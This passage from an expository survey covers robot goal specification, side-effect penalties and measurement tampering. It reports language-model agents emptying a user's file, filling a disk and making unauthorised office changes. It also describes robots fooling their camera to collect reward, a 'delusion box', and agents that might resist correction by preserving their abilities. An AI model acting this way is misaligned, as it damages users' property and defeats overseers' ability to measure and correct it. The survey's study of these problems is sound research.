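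*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) measured some of these problems on a real robot. The researchers trained three policies to imitate about 80,000 demonstrations. One took its goal as a sentence, one as a photograph and one as a line drawing, which can leave out irrelevant objects. In 15 trials, the robot had to move one object near another in a scene with five to nine unrelated objects added. The photograph policy retried excessively in 67% of trials, compared with 13% for the drawing policy. Its average position error was also larger, at 8.0 pixels against 4.8. Retrying sometimes knocked objects off the table or undid progress.

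Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the retrying to the policy's attempts to match the photograph exactly. But the extra objects also made the scene unlike the training data, which could by itself have caused the retrying. The same task without extra objects is a cleaner comparison. In that task, excessive retrying occurred in 33% of trials with photographs and 6% of trials with drawings.

The tests also included goals with too little detail, such as an instruction to move an apple near an orange when there was more than one orange. Across 15 trials with ambiguous or unfamiliar wording, the policy given sentences as goals retried excessively in 40% of cases, compared with 13% for the policy given drawings. But when the task was to stand a can or bottle upright, the policies given drawings or photographs tended to put it in the right place and stop without turning it upright.

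A photograph can also leave out important details. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing household robots, notes that objects hidden from the camera could be in several places, and that an image may not show which objects belong inside others. A photograph of a closed cupboard doesn't show where a mug inside it is. The proposal suggests also letting the agent explore kitchens that don't match the goal, so that it can learn which differences matter. For example, the owner could show it a kitchen with the tap running and tell it that this one is wrong.

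A short list of features usually has the opposite fault of specifying too little. The goal "mug on the shelf" doesn't specify whether the mug is upright, so the robot can place it either way up unless it is designed to leave unmentioned features alone, which the next section discusses. The omission is harmless if all the shortest plans keep the mug upright, but if turning it upside down saves a step, an optimal robot will do so every time.

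The owner may also find an omission harder to notice. She can see that something is wrong with her goal if the robot keeps trying to change the light. But a robot that leaves the mug upside down has fully met the goal, so she only learns about the problem when she looks at the shelf.

### How people write goals and rewards

Rani and colleagues tested whether people more often leave out too much or include too much. They expected people without AI expertise to make the first error more often. They also expected them to write and interpret goals more accurately than rewards, and to find both tasks less work with goals.

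The experiments used three small tasks: a robot that carries a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to charge its battery. Each task had six or seven yes/no facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened at random. In the main writing study, 15 people recruited online watched a video of the wanted behaviour for each task. They then wrote a goal by choosing facts, and a reward by assigning points to combinations of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Another 15 people read a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. Everyone practised with examples first and did all three tasks with both methods, in varying order, so each study collected 45 answers per method. Of the 30 participants, 21 had never taken an AI course.

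The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts. They computed the behaviour each reward would produce and compared it with the video. The table gives the number of answers, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Result in the main writing study | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and as short as possible | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 | 16 |
| Correct but underspecified | – | 4 |
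| Wrong | 37 | 24 |

Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, people chose "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end of the video. They seem to have described the steps of the task instead of its final state. Rewarding an intermediate step doesn't necessarily make the task impossible.

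Rani and colleagues then ran two smaller versions of the writing study. In one, five new participants saw videos that highlighted when facts became false. They got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right, out of 15 answers each. In the other, 15 people did only the suitcase task and assigned points to facts without actions. They got 67% of both goals and rewards right. The researchers conclude from the second version that including actions had helped people write rewards. This is doubtful, because the share of correct rewards was higher without actions than in the main study, which also used a different set of tasks.

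People predicted behaviour about equally well from goals (93% correct) and from rewards (91%), but rewards took more effort to write. Participants in the main study rated the mental demand of writing at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal. Predicting from rewards was not significantly slower or more mentally demanding than predicting from goals. In both main studies, 87% of participants found goals easier. Participants in the writing study also seem to have rated their own performance higher for goals (14.2 against 10.2), although they wrote fewer goals than rewards correctly, so people's strong preference for goals is poor evidence that they use them well.

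Overspecification was the more common error, contrary to what the researchers expected. All the correct goals and rewards in the two smaller versions were also overspecified. The formal definition allows a goal to be correct but underspecified, but the scoring didn't, because the researchers counted any goal with a missing fact as wrong. This probably doesn't change the result. One of the paper's tables labels all wrong answers in the main study as incomplete, but the text reports that 75% of the wrong goals included incorrect facts and only "0.027%" left some out. Since 0.027% of 37 answers is less than one answer, the figure was probably meant as 0.027, or one goal in 37.

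The study is weaker evidence about underspecification in everyday life. Participants chose from a complete list of six or seven facts, so they did not have to think of the facts themselves. An owner who asks for a mug on the shelf has no such list, and may never think of the glasses next to it. Participants also copied behaviour from a video instead of working out what they wanted. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to larger problems or to ones involving chance. With hundreds of features, people might well leave out more than they add.

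### Robots that ask about missing features

A robot could look for gaps in what people have told it and ask about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to a robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as a mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop, and the robot has to infer the weights.

Suppose the owner guides the robot's arm across a table several times. The mug's tilt stays within two degrees, but its distance from the laptop varies from 10 to 60 cm. Either she doesn't care about the laptop or she was concentrating on the tilt. In Merker and colleagues' model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

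exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is how much feature i matters to her and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. Only the product of the two counts. If βᵢ is 0, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever the value of θᵢ, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or did not influence the behaviour, and works out which features the owner probably neglected. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the owner, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It gives most weight to the new demonstrations when learning about that distance, and to the old ones when learning about everything else.

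In simulation, asking about the features identified this way generally recovered the intended objective with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random ones. Merker and colleagues then tested the requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. The participants all knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, first showed how it would do the task, or named the neglected feature. The researchers chose this feature in advance, so they did not test whether the robot could identify it.

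Naming the feature improved the learned objective by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. The improvement depended on a special weighting of the demonstrations, without which naming the feature also made the objective worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by justifying the weighting, since the robot can assume that people attended to the feature it named. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it.

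The requests also named a feature without specifying what kind of information the robot needed about it. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the mug as far away as possible.

In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with simple choices. The robot shows two ways of carrying the mug and asks which is better. To choose the pair, it keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It picks the pair whose answer should be most informative, which tends to be one that differs in the neglected features. In simulation, this method scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after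 ten.

A second study with 12 people tested this way of choosing questions with and without an explanation naming the neglected feature. Both the choice of questions and the explanation significantly improved the learned objective after ten questions, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanation also made questions easier to answer and reduced workload. Participants reported much lower physical demand than the people who had given demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

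Focusing on one feature for too long can make the learned objective worse. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the objective improved over the first few explained questions and then declined. The simulated person's answers concerned only that feature, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest.

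These methods learn weights, but similar questions could help with target features. If the mug's handle points in a different direction in every demonstration, the robot could ask whether the direction matters. Merker and colleagues suggest this kind of question as an extension of their first method. If the owner says no, the robot can set the handle's entry in the mask to 0. If she says yes, it still has to ask which direction she wants. The robot can only ask about the handle if somebody included its direction among the features.

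## Side effects on features the goal does not mention

Suppose two glasses stand in front of the spot on the shelf where the owner wants her mug. The robot can lift the mug over them in 21 steps or push it through them in 20. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, lifting has a value of 0.810 and pushing has a value of 0.818, so the best policy breaks the glasses. Breaking them is a *side effect*, a change that is unnecessary for the task and affects features the goal doesn't mention.

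### The indifference argument

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the standard example. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, they write, it will probably knock over the vase. The argument has four premises:

1. The goal fixes some features of the state and leaves the others free.
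2. The agent is indifferent between states that satisfy the goal, because they all earn the same reward.
3. The cheapest route to the goal sometimes changes features that the goal leaves free.
4. People care about some of those features.

An agent can therefore pursue its goal perfectly and still damage things people care about. More training doesn't help, since a better agent is more likely to find the most efficient route, even if it causes damage.

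The first two premises follow from the definition of a feature target, under which all 256 kitchens with the mug upright on the shelf were equally good. But the agent is indifferent to a free feature only as long as that feature doesn't interfere with reaching the goal. If broken glass jammed the shelf door, the robot would learn not to break the glasses. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) distinguishes side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task from those that don't, and observes that designers typically find the second kind difficult to identify in advance.

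Whether the shortest route does any damage depends on what the environment contains. In a room full of breakable objects, a policy that breaks some of them can be optimal even if its advantage is tiny, such as the single step saved in the example of the glasses.

Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because they disrupt arrangements that may reflect what people want. The glasses are upright because somebody set them that way, and a random change is more likely to spoil that arrangement than to improve it. This is plausible for a kitchen or an office, but would be less convincing for a rubbish tip, which nobody has arranged.

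### Could the designer just list what matters?

Amodei and colleagues argue that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every disruption a robot could cause. A designer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls.

This resembles the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a computer to use logic to work out the results of actions. A statement that moving a mug changes the mug's position doesn't imply anything about where the glasses are afterwards. Somebody also has to write that moving a mug doesn't move the glasses or turn on the tap, and do the same for every other fact the action leaves unchanged. If each of 20 actions changes only a few of 100 facts, this takes nearly 2,000 statements. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering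 Future Tasks* that side effects pose the same challenge, since the designer has to consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should leave alone.

Planning programs avoid most of this work by assuming by default that an action changes only the facts its description mentions. This assumption only helps a program predict what an action does, and doesn't prevent the action from breaking the glasses.

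People also forget to put some preferences on the list. According to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), such preferences are easy to forget because the environment already satisfies them. Other preferences become relevant only in a different home. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, because a designer who assumes that people sleep in beds has no reason to list this hazard.

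A partial list of side effects is still useful. It can cover fires and injuries, and the same list can serve many goals, since knocking over furniture is probably bad whatever the task. But it covers only the damage somebody thought of, and each entry needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the steps the agent would save by causing that damage.

### Keeping everything else as it was

The designer could instead protect everything by default, with a penalty proportional to the distance d(s, s₀) between the current state and the starting state. This is close to giving the robot, as its goal, a complete photograph of the kitchen in which only the mug has moved.

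The penalty causes problems when the task requires changes that the goal does not mention. To put the mug behind a glass door, the robot has to open the door, and it loses reward for as long as the door stays open. Similarly, a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. The designer can reduce the penalty until the robot breaks them, but this also reduces the penalty for every other change. The distance also doesn't reflect how serious a change is. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it treats moving a box like wedging it irreversibly into a corner.

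The penalty also fails when something other than the robot changes the world. If the owner drinks her tea, the level in the cup falls, and the robot loses reward unless it stops her. Shah and colleagues tested this kind of penalty in a simulated room with a toy train running round a track. The agent immediately broke the train, because that kept the train's location the same.

Turner and colleagues tried a similar penalty in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to fixed rules. In three tasks where the patterns mostly stayed still, the penalty prevented many side effects, though the agents earned less reward than some of the agents they were compared with. In a fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

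Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then no longer penalized for the owner's empty cup. But it isn't always clear what doing nothing means. A robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The comparison also depends on the choice of features, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing.

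Other researchers reward the agent for remaining able to return to the starting state. This allows the robot to open the door, because it can close it again. Once it breaks the first egg, however, it can't return to the starting state, so burning down the kitchen would not reduce this reward any further.

### Keeping future goals within reach

Krakovna and colleagues start from why side effects matter. People may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards, and if it has broken the vase, nobody can ask it to put flowers in there. They therefore give the agent an auxiliary reward, on top of the reward for its current task, for remaining able to reach possible future goals:

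r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),  where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Here F(i) is the probability that goal i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach it from s. Vᵢ(s) is therefore the goal-conditioned value γ^d* from the section on features, averaged over random outcomes. If goal i has become impossible, Vᵢ(s) is 0. The weight β sets how much future goals count relative to the current one.

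D(s) is a termination factor, unrelated to the distance D(φ(s), z). It is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the task continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it stops, and the next task starts from the agent's current state.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two equally likely future goals, one that takes 2 steps and another that takes 3 steps and requires an intact vase. If the vase is intact when the robot finishes, the bonus is (0.9² + 0.9³)/2 ≈ 0.77. If it is broken, only the first goal is achievable and the bonus is 0.9²/2 ≈ 0.41. The robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing its current task, which takes 3 steps if it goes through the vase and 5 if it goes around it. The table counts the bonus on the final step only.

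| | Detour, 5 steps | Shortcut, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on arrival | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Bonus before weighting | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Total with β = 1 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Total with β = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

With β = 1 the robot goes around the vase, and with β = 0.5 it goes through it. The two routes score equally at about β = 0.87.

Counting only the final step gives the robot a reason to hurry, because the bonus shrinks the later it arrives. The smaller bonuses on earlier steps remove this incentive. If the future goals stay equally far away along the route, the total value of the bonuses is the same whenever the robot finishes. If we include the earlier bonuses and assume the vase breaks on the second step of the shortcut, the break-even β falls to about 0.47, so the robot would also take the detour at β = 0.5.

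Whether the robot protects the vase also depends on what fraction of future goals need it intact. If only one in 100 does, β has to be above 23 for the detour to earn more total reward, even when every future-goal reward is counted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid estimating this fraction by treating every possible state as an equally likely goal. In the kitchen with ten yes/no features, the glasses are standing in 512 of the 1,024 states, so breaking them beyond repair makes half of the future goals unreachable.

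But the method penalizes any other permanent change to a yes/no feature just as much. If one feature records whether there is a stale loaf in the bread bin, throwing it out also makes half of the goals unreachable. The method discourages changes the robot can't undo, whether or not anybody cares about them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities of future goals from human feedback, which would take people's preferences into account but bring back the work of finding them out. If the description of the state leaves out the glasses, no future goal can involve them, so the method doesn't protect them.

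In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could without preventing the agent from completing its current task. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead have the designer set a *slack*, the largest acceptable loss on the main task. The agent learns from feedback which side effects to avoid, and reduces them as far as it can within that limit. In the example, the detour loses 0.14 of the reward for the task, so a slack of 0.15 would allow it. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for side effects that threaten safety, because it puts the task first.

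### When protecting options means interfering

Suppose the owner is about to eat a sandwich. Once she has eaten it, the robot can't achieve any future goal that involves the sandwich, so it can earn more auxiliary reward by taking the sandwich from her.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. To define it, they set the reward for the current task to 0 and choose a default policy, such as doing nothing, as the *baseline policy* π′. An interference incentive exists if some other policy then earns more auxiliary reward than π′.

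Their simplest example has two states, "whole" and "eaten". If the robot does nothing, the sandwich is eaten and can't become whole again. If the robot intervenes, the sandwich stays whole and both states remain reachable. Intervening gives more reward whenever F(whole) > (1 − γ)F(eaten). With γ = 0.9, the robot would leave the sandwich alone only if "eaten" were at least ten times as likely to be the next goal as "whole".

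To remove the incentive, they imagine a second agent that has followed π′ from the start for the same number of steps and is now in state s′. The real agent gets credit for a future goal only once both of them have reached it, so the value becomes

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

In a deterministic environment, this is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′). If the robot had done nothing, the owner would have eaten the sandwich and the vase would still be whole. Goals that need the sandwich therefore have a value of 0 from s′, so the robot gains nothing by saving it, but breaking the vase still lowers the auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with this reward, no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than π′ in deterministic environments.

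Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose somebody walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The robot should not interfere when this happens, but it should not break the vase itself when the person would have left it intact. It would have to know what the person was going to do this time, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulation. The baseline also gives the robot no reason to prevent accidents. If the cat is about to push the glasses off the shelf, the robot gains nothing by saving them, because they would have broken if it had done nothing.

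The baseline can even give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In one example, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end, and the agent gets a single reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the default course of events, so after collecting the reward, the agent can bring the world closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding every state in which the vase is safe. This is the persistent goal from the section on rewards, and here it also gives the agent a reason to keep the vase off the belt.

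### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds made of a few squares. In Sushi, a belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, and the agent can interfere by taking the dish off. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way.

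The table shows the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other environments) per episode. The "exact" agents stored the values of future goals in a lookup table, while the "network" agents estimated them with a universal value function like the one Schaul and colleagues introduced.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
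| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future goals, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future goals, exact, baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future goals, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future goals, network, baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start worked only where the agent could finish without an irreversible step. In Soko-coin, every coin the agent picks up disappears, so it loses this reward however it moves the boxes and has no reason to be careful with them. The future-goal method with exact values and a baseline made no mistakes in any world where it could run, but it ran out of memory with three coins.

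The network agents were less reliable and still broke the vase in about one in eight episodes. Their networks had only a single hidden layer of 30 units, so a larger one might do better. But these worlds contain at most a handful of things to damage, and a kitchen has far more states whose values an agent would need to estimate.

### Two related penalties

*Relative reachability*, an earlier method by Krakovna and others, penalises the agent for every state that is harder to reach than it would have been under the baseline. If a state is n steps away now and would have been n′ steps away under the baseline, the penalty for that state is max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n). With γ = 0.9, a state that is 5 steps away instead of 3 adds about 0.14 to the penalty. When nothing is random, this penalty creates the same incentives as the future-goal method with a baseline.

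*Attainable utility preservation* replaces future goals with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. The agent's reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where n is the number of auxiliary functions, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary function i after taking action a. Because of the absolute value, an action costs just as much if it makes the agent better able to earn these rewards as if it makes it less able.

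Turner and colleagues applied this to SafeLife, which has billions of states. They used only one auxiliary function, produced by a network that had learned to compress random views of the game into a single number. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent earned 111% as much reward as an agent without the penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. In one of the three tasks without such cells, it caused 28% as many side effects and earned more reward. The results were weaker in the other two tasks, where it caused about three quarters as many side effects in one and 63% as many in the other, and earned less reward in the latter. They tested the agent in the same environments they had trained it in. When they made λ too large, the agent stopped moving.

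Surprisingly, a single arbitrary reward function works. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern makes many different rewards harder to earn, so almost any one of them can reveal the damage.

This method compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, whereas the future-goal method compares it with doing nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues show the difference with a robot that has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so a comparison from the current state gives it no reason to close the door. If that comparison includes later effects, the robot is penalised for opening the door, but it receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A comparison from the start does give it a reason to close the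 door, because the vase would have survived if the robot had stayed at home.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a justification for this family of methods. They model an agent that starts with only a probability distribution over its designer's possible objectives and learns the true one at some unknown later time. They prove that the best policy until then balances expected reward now against the ability to achieve the objectives the designer might reveal. The future-goal method is approximately the special case in which every state is equally likely to be the objective.

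They also warn that an agent that preserves its own abilities too well might prevent people from correcting it. A more ordinary problem is that the methods measure what the robot can still do, but not what its owner can. If a kitchen robot puts every glass on a top shelf that only it can reach, its own future goals remain two steps away, while the owner can no longer get a drink without asking.

### Preferences in the state people left behind

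All of these penalties treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Shah and colleagues instead try to use the state in which the robot finds the room to infer what people want. If someone has been walking about the room and a fragile vase in the middle is still whole, they must have gone round it, so they probably care about it. The carpet would look the same whether or not they cared about it, so it provides little evidence of their preferences.

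Their algorithm assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s), and that she usually chooses good actions for it. It looks for the weights θ that make the observed state s₀ most likely, adding up the probabilities of everything she could have done that ends in s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₀, a₀ | θ)

The robot then adds these inferred preferences to its stated goal. Shah and colleagues compared this method with the penalty on deviations from the starting state and with relative reachability.

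| What the robot should do | Stated goal only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round a vase in the middle of the room | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave a running toy train alone | no | no | yes | yes |
| Carry on harvesting apples | no | no | no | yes |
| Put a battery in the train, unasked | no | no | no | yes |
| Go round a vase far from Alice's path | no | yes | yes | no |

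In the battery test, the train stops unless somebody replaces its battery. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage. The inference method infers that Alice wants the train to run, because one battery is missing and the train is still running. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, since the evidence hardly distinguishes the two preferences, but the mistake was harmless in this test.

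The last row shows a failure of the inference method. The far-away vase was not near any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The method therefore gives the vase a weight near zero, and the robot walks through it. This happens only when the robot knows where Alice started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have broken the vase, so its survival suggests that she cares about it.

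The method needs more information than the penalties do. Shah and colleagues gave it the exact rules of the environment and a hand-written list of features, including the number of broken vases. The robot only had to work out how much that feature mattered, but a designer who never thought of vases would not have listed it.

### Agents that operate computers

Side effects also occur outside gridworlds, in language-model agents that use computers on people's behalf. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a script to append one file to another and renumber the lines, without adding the same text again if the script was rerun. The agent prevented repeated additions by emptying the source file. The task's test checked only the combined file, whose contents were exactly right. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent noticed that a computer had only about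 398 MB of free disk space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task, after which the disk was full.

Both cases fit the argument about the box and the vase, because the damage made the task easier. But these agents were not trained from scratch to reach a feature target. They learned from human writing, which contains plenty of evidence that people mind losing their files, so strict indifference is only one possible explanation. They may instead have failed to notice the consequence, or misjudged what the user would accept.

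Researchers have begun to measure how often agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program compared every change the agent made with this list. The agent made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal.

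The second figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before doing anything. These tasks had no goal conditions, so every run counted as successful. Excluding these tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate over all tasks ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

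Many of these changes did not save the agent any effort. For example, when a user asked for a reply to a customer's email, some agents also commented on a related internal ticket, which the task did not require. The indifference argument explains why an agent might fail to avoid such a change, but not why it made one. Perhaps the agent was trying to be helpful.

Newer models did much worse in tests by Chen and colleagues, who reworded ordinary programming tasks until an agent completed one while causing harm, then kept the 150 best examples. On these, agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.1% of tasks on average, but only 37.0% without the particular harm being tested for. Because the researchers chose tasks that had already led to harm, the results can't show how common the problem is. They do show that the same situations lead different models to cause harm, since none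 of these agents had taken part in selecting the tasks.

User reports have a similar limitation. Nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the reports can't show how often agents cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files, and 42% of these involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. This suggests that checking only the project folder would miss much of the damage.

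A list of authorised changes reverses the designer's list of vases by naming what may change and forbidding everything else. This is practical for office software, where each change is a separate recorded operation and the program can identify who made it. Even there, when three annotators reviewed a sample of changes, they reached no clear majority on some of them. Where they did, the majority matched the list in 72 of 78 cases. The approach is impractical for a kitchen robot, which moves air, dust and crumbs with every swing of its arm, because nobody could authorise each change separately.

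The agent can also ask before it acts, as the robots in the previous section did about missing features. In a study on 115 of the office tasks, telling three models to confirm changes with the user reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

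## The feature that is measured and the outcome that is meant

A side effect involves a feature that the goal leaves out. The features that the goal includes can also cause problems for the owner, because a real robot compares her target with numbers that a program computes from a camera image, not with the kitchen itself.

### Outcome, state and measurement

So far, φ has taken the state as its input. That works in a simulator, but in a kitchen the program has only the sensors' record, o, from which it estimates the features. If we write this estimate as φ̂(o), the reward depends on D(φ̂(o), z), and three things can come apart:

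- The *outcome* is what the owner has in mind, which is a mug on her shelf that she can drink from.
- The *state* includes where the mug actually is and what condition it is in.
- The *measurement* is φ̂(o), the coordinates that the program computes for the mug.

| Kitchen | Measurement matches the target | Mug is at the target | Owner has what she meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound mug on the shelf | yes | yes | yes |
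| Cracked mug on the shelf | yes | yes | no |
| Mug on the counter, camera tilted | yes | no | no |
| Mug on the floor, picture of a mug in front of the lens | yes | no | no |
| Sound mug on the shelf, steam on the lens | no | yes | yes |

The robot gets the same reward in the first four kitchens and less in the last, although the owner would be happy with the last and not with the three before it.

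Both tricks with the camera are easy. If the camera is level with the shelf and 2 metres away, and the counter is 55 cm below the shelf, tilting the camera down by about 15 degrees makes a mug on the counter appear where a mug on the shelf used to appear in the image. A picture held 20 cm from the lens needs to be only a tenth as tall as the real mug. If tilting the camera takes 5 steps and carrying the mug takes 80, then with γ = 0.99 the discounted reward is 0.95 for tilting and 0.45 for carrying. The robot can learn to tilt the camera without planning to deceive anyone. If its arm knocks the camera once during practice and it receives the reward, the learning algorithm reinforces the knock as it would any other action that led to reward.

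The engineer can bolt the camera to a wall out of the arm's reach. This prevents the tilt, but not the picture.

### Environmental goals

An *environmental goal* is a goal about the world outside the agent, not its sensor readings. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) asks how to train a system to pursue such a goal even when the system could interfere with the signal its trainers use to represent the goal. In the paper's example, the goal is to have a sandwich in the room. The trainers could represent this goal by putting various objects on a scale in front of a camera and labeling the readings, or by having a person in the room press a button whenever there is food.

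If the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person, these data fit the goal of providing a sandwich just as well as the goal of providing the readings of one. The trainers could add more sensors, each harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would keep working as systems become more capable. They want a system that would give a low score to fooling every sensor at once, even if it could do so.

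The goal they sketch is a feature target. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the state that the system infers becomes the goal state G. The utility of any other state S is minus the distance between φ(S) and φ(G). Everything then depends on φ, and they test possible choices against three states:

- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
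- In state C, it has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a simulated world of its own making, a "delusion box", in which there is a sandwich.

A and B produce the same readings now, but if the camera moves, it will show that the sandwich in B is paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that φ(S) makes it easy to predict future readings given any actions. Since A and B lead to different predictions, φ(A) and φ(B) should then be far apart.

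This fails for C, because a good enough simulation produces the same readings as A whatever the system does next. Their second suggestion uses the moment just before the system enters the simulation, when it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich. That state leads to different predictions from A, so its features should be far from φ(A), say 10 away. If φ(C) were within 1 of φ(A), the features would have to jump by at least 9 in the step into the simulation. If the designer requires φ to change by at most 2 per step, φ(C) must be at least 8 away from φ(A), and C gets a low score.

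Taylor and colleagues present this as an idea to explore, which nobody had yet formalised or tested. It seems to have two weaknesses. The limit applies to each step, so a system could still enter its simulated world gradually. Ordinary events can also be sudden, such as a mug falling off a shelf and breaking, and a φ that may only change slowly would register them late. Taylor and colleagues concede that a system has little reason to build a virtual world when making a sandwich is easier, but they expect the incentive to grow with the difficulty of the task.

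Another approach is to treat the reward as evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself. Taylor and colleagues credit Everitt and Hutter with showing in 2016 that this is possible in some cases. A robot designed this way could learn that a knocked camera gives bad evidence and stop relying on it. But the designer still has to provide a representation of the world's state and a starting distribution over possible goals that includes the right one.

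### The pointers problem

Now suppose the robot's sensors were perfect and it always knew the full state of the kitchen, as its own model describes it. The owner's goal would still have to refer to something in that model. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is difficult in itself. His argument uses the idea of a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model infers and does not observe directly. It can be laid out in five steps:

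1. People mostly value things that they infer. Their eyes receive light, but they care about trees, cars and other people's happiness.
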